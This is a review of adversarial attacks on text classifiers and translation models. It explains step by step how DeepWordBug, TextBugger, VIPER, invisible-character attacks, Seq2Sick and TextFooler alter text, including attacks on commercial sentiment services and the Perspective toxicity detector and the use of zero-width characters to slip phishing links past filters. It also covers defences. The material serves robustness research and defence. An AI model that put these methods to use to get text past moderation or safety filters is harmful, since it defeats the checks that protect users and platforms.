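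Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor guide to a word's importance, but their figures may exaggerate how poor it is. On AG's News, the gradient method reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative fall of 46%, but their average counts it as 10%. Using 46% would raise the average to 21%, still well below the other scores.

A budget of 30 is also large for short texts. Emails in the Enron data average 190 words, so 30 misspellings affect 16% of the words. Stories in AG's News average about 41 words, so the same budget allows nearly three quarters of them to be misspelled. Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would understand the results, but they did not test this, and more than half of the words in one of their sample emails are misspelled. They found that many attacks succeeded with a budget of only five.

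Altered texts made for one LSTM also transferred well to other LSTMs, reducing their accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%, even when the models used different word embeddings. Rejecting uncertain answers would not protect a classifier either, because on the Enron emails, 90% of the successful attacks produced a wrong label with more than 0.9 confidence.

### How TextBugger works

DeepWordBug makes each edit at random, without checking its effect. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses the victim model's output to choose between several edits, and stops as soon as the label changes.

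1. It splits the text into sentences and runs the model on each one separately. It sets aside any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text and sorts the rest by the model's confidence.
2. In the highest-ranked sentence, it deletes each word in turn and notes how far the confidence in the original label falls.
3. Starting with the word whose deletion hurts most, it tries up to five edits and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most.
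4. It uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and altered texts into vectors. If their cosine similarity is 0.8 or less, it gives up. If the similarity is higher and the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it continues with the next word.

Ranking the sentences first saves time because a long review may describe the plot at length and give its verdict in only a sentence or two.

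Four of the five edits change characters. TextBugger can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard. It never deletes or swaps the first or last letter. It swaps letters only in words of more than four letters and inserts spaces only in words of fewer than six, because a space might split a longer word into two real ones. The fifth edit replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in the GloVe word embeddings.

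In an example with invented values, a word-level classifier rates the one-sentence review "The script is weak and the ending is awful" negative with a confidence of 0.96. Deleting "script" or "ending" lowers the confidence by 0.01 or 0.02, deleting "weak" lowers it by 0.12, and deleting "awful" lowers it by 0.30. TextBugger therefore changes "awful" first, then "weak" if the classifier still rates the review negative.

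| Edit | "awful" | Confidence in "negative" | "weak" | Confidence after both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | aw ful | 0.57 | wea k | 0.46 |
| Delete a letter | awfl | 0.64 | wek | 0.41 |
| Swap two letters | afwul | 0.64 | too short | |
| Replace a character | awfu1 | 0.64 | we@k | 0.41 |
| Replace the word | terrible | 0.95 | poor | 0.56 |

Deleting, swapping or replacing characters in "awful" has the same effect each time because the model maps every result to the "unknown" token. Inserting a space has a larger effect because it splits the word in two, and "aw" may be in the vocabulary with its own meaning. Substituting "terrible" barely helps because that word is in the vocabulary too. TextBugger keeps "aw ful", but the model still classifies the review as negative, with a confidence of 0.57. It then alters "weak", and either "wek" or "we@k" lowers the confidence to 0.41.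 If the similarity is still above 0.8, the attack has succeeded with "The script is we@k and the ending is aw ful".

In a white-box attack, TextBugger ranks words with the Jacobian instead of ranking sentences and deleting words. The importance of word xᵢ is ∂F_y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the confidence F in the correct class y changes with that word. TextBugger still runs the model to compare possible edits, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to choose the edit. The white-box attack succeeded against 95.2% of IMDB film reviews for logistic regression (a linear model), 90.5% for a CNN and 86.7% for an LSTM, and changed 4% to 7% of the words. Altering 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3% of reviews.

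### The attack on commercial services

Li and colleagues then attacked commercial services available in 2018, using IMDB reviews, which average 216 words. They reported the results to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in the next version, so the figures describe the services as they were at that time.

| Service | Original accuracy | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words TextBugger changed |
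|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |

On Amazon's service, 1.2% amounts to two or three words per review, and the average attack took 4.61 seconds. Results were similar on shorter reviews. On a set of film reviews averaging 32 words, TextBugger succeeded against Azure 96.8% of the time and changed 4.2% of the words, or one or two per review.

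The comparison with DeepWordBug is not entirely even, because Li and colleagues had DeepWordBug change a fixed 10% of the words, while TextBugger could keep making changes until the text was no longer similar enough to the original. TextBugger may therefore owe some of its successes on difficult reviews to being able to change more words. But on average it changed less than 10% of the words on each of these services, so most of its advantage probably comes from testing the edits before choosing one.

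Inserting spaces was the most common successful edit against the Amazon and Azure services, while replacing characters was the most common against IBM's. Sometimes capitalizing a letter was enough to change the result. Li and colleagues suspect that some models had separate embeddings for "no" and "No".

Toxicity detectors held out better. TextBugger succeeded against Perspective 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for DeepWordBug.

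TextBugger's altered texts transferred only moderately well. On the two sets of film reviews, texts that fooled one of the researchers' own models fooled a different model or service between 14.5% and 39.5% of the time. On toxic comments, the range was 21.5% to 54.3%. DeepWordBug's texts transferred better, but the models it attacked were all LSTMs and it always made as many edits as it was allowed. TextBugger stops as soon as the model it is attacking changes its answer, so its edits may not be enough to fool another model.

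### What human readers noticed

To test whether the edits changed how people judged the texts, Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts from the film reviews and online comments to 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The target models had misclassified every altered text. The workers labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, almost the same as the 95.5% for the originals, and most of their mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts.

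The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of the edits and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts, so the attack's edits were no more noticeable than ordinary errors. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest. The workers often noticed "0" in place of "o" but seldom "1" in place of "l".

People notice DeepWordBug's misspellings more when they are looking for them. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) examines attacks, including DeepWordBug, on language models that review scientific papers. When annotators compared long articles, they had trouble identifying those with DeepWordBug's misspellings. Once they knew about the attack and read closely, they found 96% of the changes.

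### Spelling correction and retraining

Anyone who runs a classifier can correct a text's spelling before classifying it. Gao and colleagues did this with a simple automatic corrector and an LSTM that classified news stories with 88.45% accuracy.

| DeepWordBug's edit in each chosen word | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and correction |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
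| One swap | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One letter substituted | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

The corrector undid most of the damage from single edits, though it was less effective against deletions than against other edits. It failed when two letters were missing, because too little of the word remained. An attacker who knows about the corrector can misspell words more badly, but this also makes them harder for readers to recognize.

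Li and colleagues tested a stronger corrector from Microsoft that takes the surrounding words into account. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger's success rate fell from 100% to 32.2% on Azure, from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon and from 70.1% to 22.2% on Google. On Perspective it fell from 60.1% to 35.6%. The corrector reversed fewer than 10% of the word replacements, because a replacement such as "terrible" is correctly spelled. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more of these replacements. TextBugger made the texts in these tests without the corrector in place. An attacker who queried the service through the corrector could discard the edits it repairs and would probably succeed more often.

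Both groups also tried adversarial training. Gao and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 altered texts along with the originals. Its accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly. Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data of each of their own models.

| Model, on IMDB | Success rate before | Success rate after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
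|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 28.0% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| CNN | 90.5% | 15.7% | 89.4% | 85.3% |
| LSTM | 86.7% | 11.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The "after" column shows how many altered texts still fooled the retrained model. It doesn't show how well a new attack on that model would have worked, and when HotFlip attacked its own retrained model, the new attack usually succeeded. Li and colleagues say the defence is limited against attacks whose methods the defender doesn't know. The CNN also lost about four points of accuracy on unaltered text.

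### Look-alike and invisible characters

TextBugger's substitution of "1" for "l" is one of many edits that replace a character with one that looks similar. Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters, includes thousands that resemble ordinary letters, such as accented letters or letters from other alphabets. A model treats "ŵ" and "w" as different symbols, but most readers will hardly notice the change.

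Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, used this difference to build an attack called VIPER. It replaces each character, with a chosen probability, by one of up to 20 similar-looking ones. It does not rank words or query the model, but some systems lost up to 82% of their performance. Six people who tried to restore the original sentences got at least 93% of the characters right on average, even when VIPER had replaced 80% of them. Eger and colleagues tried to defend the systems with embeddings computed from pictures of the characters, adversarial training, and rules that convert characters back. All three helped considerably, but none restored the performance the systems had on unaltered text.

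Other characters are invisible on the screen. In 2022, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues published attacks that combine look-alikes, invisible characters, and control codes that delete or reorder text, according to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022). The altered sentence looks the same as the original, but the model receives unknown words or the wrong pieces of words. Of all text attacks, these come closest to the imperceptible changes that attackers make to images. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which studied the use of zero-width characters to attack commercial text services, notes that criminals had already used them. In 2018, a security company found them in phishing emails, where they broke up malicious links so that Microsoft's filters would miss them.

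### Current language models and typing errors

Most current language models process a misspelled word in pieces rather than as "unknown", so they can often work out the intended word from the pieces and the context. Researchers still use the older attacks to measure robustness. For example, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) counts TextBugger among three well-established attacks for this purpose.

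Most recent evidence concerns accidental errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates typing mistakes. It replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, leaves letters out, adds extra ones, and transposes letters typed with different hands. It leaves numbers alone so that a typo can't change a sum. They tested 18 open models from three families in 12 languages. The table shows how much typos in 10% of the words lowered the average score of the instruction-tuned versions, relative to the score on clean text.

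| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the three families. Losses also varied by language, which the averages don't show. In English, the Gemma models did 2.0% better with typos than without, presumably by chance, while OLMo lost 3.0%. Qwen lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

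Typos hurt classification less than question answering. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage fell from just over 50% to about 45%. On mathematical problems, typos in 70% of the words reduced their accuracy from around 40% to around 27%.

The kind of typo also mattered. Zhao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages, comparing their keyboard errors with edits that ignored the keyboard layout, much like DeepWordBug's. With 70% of the words altered, the model solved 38.8% of the mathematical problems with keyboard errors and only 12.0% with the arbitrary edits. They suggest this is because models have seen many human typing errors in their training data. If so, an attacker would do better with misspellings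 that people don't normally make.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In its summary of earlier tests, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4 as the most robust model tested and close to human readers in coping with misspellings.

A model's accuracy on clean text does not reliably predict how well it handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Typos reduced accuracy more than missing punctuation, lower-case text or swapped words did, although each test used only 500 requests and a single random set of errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

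## Typing errors and targeted edits in machine translation

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. A translation model instead produces a sentence word by word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and most sentences have several acceptable translations. Almost any edit to the source changes something in the output, often harmlessly, so an attack on a translation model needs a different definition of success.

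Some translation errors matter much more than others. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) point out that translating "good morning" as "attack them" is much worse than translating it as "fish bicycle". Facebook's translator produced "attack them" in 2017, when it mistook an Arabic word for another that differed by one character, leading to a wrongful arrest.

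### Five kinds of noise

The simplest measure of success is the fall in average translation quality. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, measured it with BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation and penalizes output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. They did not search for harmful edits. They altered every word they could, in one of five ways:

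- Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "noise" into "nosie".
- Scrambling the middle of the word turns it into "nisoe".
- Scrambling all the letters turns it into "iones".
- Hitting a neighbouring key turns it into "noide".
- Human errors are misspellings and wrong word forms that people had actually written, taken from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' texts. Belinkov and Bisk had such errors for 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts.

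Three systems translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. The char2char system reads and writes single characters, Nematus works with pieces of words, and charCNN builds a vector for each word from its letters. On German, Nematus's BLEU score fell from 34.22 to 3.39 with letter swaps, 0.61 with keyboard errors and 10.68 with human errors. The score of charCNN, the most robust system, fell from 34.79 to 9.25, 6.40 and 14.02 respectively. Human errors probably did less damage partly because they affected fewer words.

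People cope with typing errors much better than machine translation models do. A German speaker easily translated a passage about a Cambridge study of reading in which the words were scrambled, whereas the model char2char produced "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

Human spelling errors lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's own spelling checker for each mistake raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of word forms, the corrections lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

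### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. The table gives its BLEU scores on French.

| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Scrambled middles | Full scrambles | Keyboard errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
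| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Full scrambles, keyboard and human errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

A model trained on full scrambles could also handle swaps and scrambled middles, but training on swaps did not prepare a model for full scrambles. The model trained on full scrambles had learned to give the letters in a word nearly equal weight, so their order hardly mattered. That didn't help with keyboard errors, which introduce a wrong letter. Training on the mixture gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by about five and a half points.

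Only training on human errors helped the model handle human errors, and the score of 36.00 probably overstates the improvement. The training and test errors came from the same list, which had an average of 2.7 variants per French word, so the model had probably seen many of the test misspellings during training.

Training on artificial noise can help models handle human errors if the noise resembles those errors more closely. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that a third came from spelling a word as it sounds and another third from leaving letters out. Their artificial noise included neither kind of error. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a different mixture, which included inserted letters, and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to human errors. The mixture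 made no significant difference on a collection of social media posts.

### Removing or replacing a chosen word

An attacker who adds random noise can't control which translation errors result. Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose edits to the source text of a character-level translator, and extended the estimate to cover swaps of neighbouring letters. On German text, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, which was good enough for choosing between edits.

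Gradients hardly helped when the aim was only to ruin the translation. With one swap in every German word, BLEU fell to 4.94 when the gradient chose the swaps and to 4.74 when they were random. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that average damage is a poor test of an attacker when the system breaks this easily, and they set two more specific goals.

In a controlled attack, the attacker removes a chosen word t from the translation by maximizing J(x, t), the loss on that word alone. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces t with another word t′ by maximizing −J(x, t′), which makes t′ more likely. The rest of the translation should stay as it was, so an attack counts as successful only if

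BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α,

where T is the original translation, T_adv is the translation after the attack, and T_p is a perfect result in which only the chosen word has changed. The division is necessary because even a perfect result differs from T by one word. If T_p scores 80 against T and T_adv scores 60, the ratio is 0.75, so the attack succeeds when α is 0.7 and fails when α is 0.8.

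The success rate therefore depends on α, and Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted it as a curve instead of giving a single figure. For both goals, the gradient attacker succeeded significantly more often than one making random edits. It needed an average of 1.9 character changes and 2,300 queries to remove a word from a translation of French, while the random attacker needed 7.7 changes and 8,900 queries. The change counts include attacks that removed the word but garbled the rest.

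Replacing a word was much harder, and the difficulty depended on the new word. Attacks aiming for the translator's 100th most likely word in that place succeeded less than a tenth as often as those aiming for the second most likely.

Changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" and left the rest of the translation intact, a ratio of 1.00. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the translator's 100th choice, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No German reader would recognize the altered word, so it's hard to say what a correct translation would be. The attack could change up to 20% of the characters in a text, and all of those changes could be in one word.

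Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a French model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of noise. It scored 34.55 on clean text but only 7.08 when an attack used the gradient to choose one edit for every word. A model trained on gradient-chosen edits scored 37.15 on clean text and 31.94 under attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model, because the attack on it started from text that already contained the noise it was trained on. Even so, training on random errors gave little protection against edits chosen with the gradient.

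### Forcing a different translation

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) replaced whole words and had more ambitious goals. They sought either a translation that shared no words with the original translation or one that contained certain keywords. A single keyword can be enough to do harm. If "verhaftet" replaces "hilft" in a German sentence about a policeman and protesters, the policeman arrests the protesters instead of helping them.

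Both goals use the translator's raw score for each possible word at each position, since it outputs the word with the highest score. For the first goal, the attack minimizes the sum over all positions t of

max(−ε, z_t(original word) − highest z_t of any other word),

where z_t is the raw score and ε is a safety margin. If "Kind" scores 7 and its closest rival 5, the term is 2. Once the rival reaches 8, the term is −1, and with ε = 1 the attack gains nothing by pushing further. For a keyword, the attack measures how far the keyword trails the leading word at each position and works on the smallest gap, so the keyword can appear wherever it fits most easily. With several keywords, a position that one has taken is closed to the others.

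Seq2Sick finds replacement words by adjusting the embeddings of all the source words together. A penalty keeps most of them unchanged, and after each step the attack replaces every embedding with that of the nearest real word. When Cheng and colleagues made this replacement only at the end, on a system that summarizes news, all 100 attacks failed.

The attacks targeted an LSTM that translated English into German, using 500 sentences averaging 11.5 words. The last column gives the similarity between the altered source and the original, where 1 means identical.

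| Goal | Success rate | Words changed | BLEU between the two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

Forcing three keywords into the translation meant replacing almost half the source sentence. The no-overlap goal is easier to meet than it sounds, because the two translations only have to differ at each word position. In one published success, "Wasser" (water) is the fourth word of one translation and the fifth word of the other.

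More seriously, the edits changed the meaning of the source sentences. "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". To force "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation, the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", but translating the inserted "dog" as "Hund" is correct.

Cheng and colleagues checked for changes in meaning with a sentiment classifier, using news texts from the summarization task. The classifier rated only 2.2% of the altered texts differently from the originals. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, since a sentence about a child and one about trade unionists can both be neutral.

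### Comparing the damage on both sides

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, made meaning part of the definition of success. An attack succeeds only if the translation loses more meaning than the source did. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered sources, from 0 to 1. Let a be the similarity of the original translation to a human reference, and b that of the translation after the attack. Then

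d_tgt = (a − b) / a, or 0 if b is at least as large as a,

S = s_src + d_tgt.

The attack succeeds if S > 1, or equivalently if d_tgt > 1 − s_src. The term 1 − s_src is the share of meaning the source has lost.

Suppose an attack lowers a translation's similarity to the reference from 0.60 to 0.15, so d_tgt is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If a small misspelling did this and the source similarity is 0.80, S is 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 and the attack succeeds. If the attacker rewrote most of the sentence and the source similarity is 0.20, S is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95 and the attack fails, although the translation is just as bad.

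In one real case from Michel and colleagues, three misspellings in a French sentence about lawsuits, including "dierctement" for "directement", reduced the translation to "de plus." (S = 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65). In another, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which counted as a failure (S = 0.54 + 0 = 0.54). That classification is doubtful, because most French readers would understand the misspelled sentence, and its translation, "This is. in 1969.", has lost the month. It scored no worse than the original translation, "This was in July 1969.", probably because the reference also began with "This is".

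The result therefore depends on how one measures similarity. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French sources and 1,200 pairs of English translations from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, well formed). They then calculated how closely three automatic measures correlated with these ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Measure | What it compares | French sources | English translations |
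|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | exact word sequences | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | words, including word forms and synonyms | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | short character sequences | 0.586 | 0.497 |

The chrF metric agreed best with human judgments, although its lead over METEOR in English was not significant. Its agreement was still only moderate, and fell to a correlation of 0.383 when the source text had swapped letters.

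They then used chrF to compare three gradient-guided attacks, each replacing three words. The figures are for a word-level LSTM translating French into English.

| Allowed replacements | s_src | d_tgt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| The 10 nearest words in embedding space | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but under the new criterion only letter swaps had an average S above 1 for every model and language pair. The measure favours letter swaps somewhat, because a word with two letters swapped keeps many of its character sequences, while a good synonym may share none. With METEOR as the measure, substituting the nearest words preserved the German and Czech sources better than swapping letters did.

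Whether an edit preserves meaning also matters for training. When Michel and colleagues trained the French model only on letter-swapped sentences, the damage from letter swaps fell from 0.236 to 0.157, with almost no loss on clean text. Training on unrestricted replacements raised the damage to 0.257 and made translations of clean text worse, because it taught the model to give the old translation for sentences whose meaning had changed.

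### Noisy text and newer translators

Later systems handle misspellings far better, even without being specially trained to do so. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one language pair, with NLLB, which covers 202 languages, and with two language models, TowerInstruct and the now outdated GPT-3.5. They scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that compares each translation with its source and a reference translation. The table shows how many COMET points each system would lose when translating English into French if every word contained an error.

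| System | Score on clean text | Loss from swapped letters | Loss from keyboard errors | Loss from doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 47.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 | 3.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The four systems perform almost equally on clean text but very differently on noisy text, and neither size nor the number of languages fully explains the difference. Swaps degraded the translations of M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as those of OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size did much better.

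Real text has far fewer errors than these tests. Only about 2% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts were misspelled, and GPT-3.5 led OPUS by less than four points when translating those posts into French. Robust systems' mistakes are also harder to notice. NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the French sources became noisier, so a reader who sees only the translation may not notice that it has become less accurate.

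Typing errors still reduce the quality of more recent models' translations. In 2025 tests with simulated typing mistakes, Zhao and colleagues found that translation from English withstood the errors better than translation into English. This is probably because the models have seen more English, including misspelled English, than any other language. TowerInstruct shows the same pattern in Peters and Martins's figures, losing 18.7 points from swaps in English sources and 27.6 from swaps in French ones. Both studies used preset errors rather than edits chosen to do the most damage.

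Users can also make mistakes in the prompt that asks a language model for a translation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested seven patterns of these errors on six models and three language pairs. The errors mainly made the models worse at following instructions, so they added unwanted text or translated into the wrong language. The translations themselves were mostly as good as before, and the choice of prompt usually mattered more than the errors in it.

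## Replacing words with near-synonyms

An attacker who replaces words only with other real words gets past a spelling corrector, but has to find replacements that keep the meaning. HotFlip's strict rules for word swaps left few that worked. Later attackers relaxed the rules, changed more words and reduced some classifiers' accuracy to almost zero.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides word-substitution attacks into two steps. The attacker first lists candidate replacements for each word, then searches for a combination that changes the label, using at most one candidate per word. The two steps are independent, so any method of listing candidates can be combined with any search method.

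### Where the candidate words come from

Ordinary word embeddings, such as GloVe, reflect which words occur near each other. Synonyms get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, but so do antonyms. For example, "good" and "bad" can both complete the sentence "The acting was...". An attacker who replaced words with their nearest neighbours could therefore reverse a review's verdict.

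Counter-fitting, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, adjusts trained word embeddings by pulling listed synonyms together and pushing listed antonyms apart. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) and *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, both took their candidate replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. Only the attacker uses these embeddings, and the victim model keeps its own.

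Many of the remaining neighbours are not synonyms. Jin and colleagues found "mise" among the candidates for "place", and "diction" among those for "expressive". The embeddings also give each word a single vector, regardless of its sense in the sentence. When Liu and colleagues ran attacks with these embeddings, "a poor script" became "a needy script", and "just pointless" became "righteous vain".

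WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. PWWS doesn't identify which sense of a word the writer meant, so it can change "the acting is poor" to "the acting is short".

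PWWS also replaces names with other names of the same type, such as one place with another. It picks a name that is common in texts of other classes. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, Mel Gibson became David Gibson. Ren and colleagues print a negative film review that the classifier labeled positive with 89.77% confidence after a single change. The attack had put a 7 into the rating "1/10", which changes the score the reviewer gave.

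A third source is HowNet, a dictionary that describes each word by its sememes, the smallest units of meaning. In 2020, Yuan Zang and colleagues used it to swap words that have the same sememes. This method allows sensible swaps such as "film" for "movie", but in Liu and colleagues' runs it also turned "a stupid film with lousy plot" into "a bookish snapshot with spongy plot".

### Letting a language model fill the gap

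None of these lists takes account of the rest of the sentence. BERT does, because Google trained it to fill in hidden words from their context. In 2020, three groups used such masked language models to propose replacements. BAE, by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, replaces words and inserts new ones. BERT-Attack, by Linyang Li and colleagues, ranks the words by how strongly the victim reacts to them, then works down the ranking and tests BERT's proposals. CLARE, by Dianqi Li and colleagues, uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and makes three kinds of edit, illustrated here with invented phrases:

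- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, so "a good film" might become "a decent film".
- Insert adds a gap beside a word, so "a good film" might become "a good little film".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words behind one gap, so "a really good film" might become "a great film".

Inserting and merging change the length of the text, which a one-for-one swap can't do.

The proposals usually fit the sentence, but they don't have to mean the same as the original word. If an attacker hides "good" in "the acting is good", then "great", "bad" and "terrible" all fit the gap. This brings back the antonyms that counter-fitting had removed. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reran BAE in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* and printed some of its output. BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a description of a film, and changed "tears cascade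 over the screen" to "greed cascade over the pages".

Attackers try to screen out such changes with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model that TextBugger used to compare whole sentences, but it is not very good at this. BAE had no list of synonyms to keep it close to the original meaning, yet its altered texts scored almost as high as those of A2T, a 2021 attack that takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. Against a CNN that classified film reviews, the average similarity to the originals was 0.85 for BAE and 0.86 for A2T.

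### Two swaps that only work together

Suppose a classifier rates "This film is clever and charming" positive with a confidence of 0.90. The attacker can replace only "clever" and "charming", and has two near-synonyms for each. The table gives invented confidences for all nine versions, and the label changes when the confidence falls below 0.50.

| | charming | lovely | delightful |
|---|---|---|---|
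| **clever** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| **smart** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| **ingenious** | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

A greedy search that starts with "clever" replaces it with "smart", because 0.70 is the lowest value in the first column. With "smart" in place, the best second word is "delightful", at 0.58. The search has no more words to replace, so the attack fails. "This film is ingenious and delightful" would have succeeded at 0.41, but choosing "smart" first excluded it.

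An objective is submodular if a swap never helps more once other swaps are in place. Greedy search on such an objective has a guaranteed limit on how far it can fall short of the best solution. The objective in the example is not submodular, because "delightful" lowers the confidence by 0.06 on its own but by 0.39 after "ingenious". Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts from three datasets, each with a trained classifier, and found a submodular objective for only one of them.

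### Greedy searches

TextFooler's search is greedy. It needs the victim's confidence values but not its gradients.

1. It ranks the words as TextBugger does, by how far the confidence in the correct label falls when it deletes each one. If a deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score.
2. For the highest-ranked word, it lists up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings whose cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7.
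3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those for which the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity is too low.
5. If any candidate changes the label, it uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

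Jin and colleagues describe the fourth step as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the previous altered one. Under the pseudocode's comparison, a text could drift a little further from the original with every swap and still pass.

They also tested the attack without its first step, ranking the words, and without its fourth, the similarity check. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews after the attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack. Removing the similarity check lowered accuracy only to 6.2%, so the check blocked few successful attacks.

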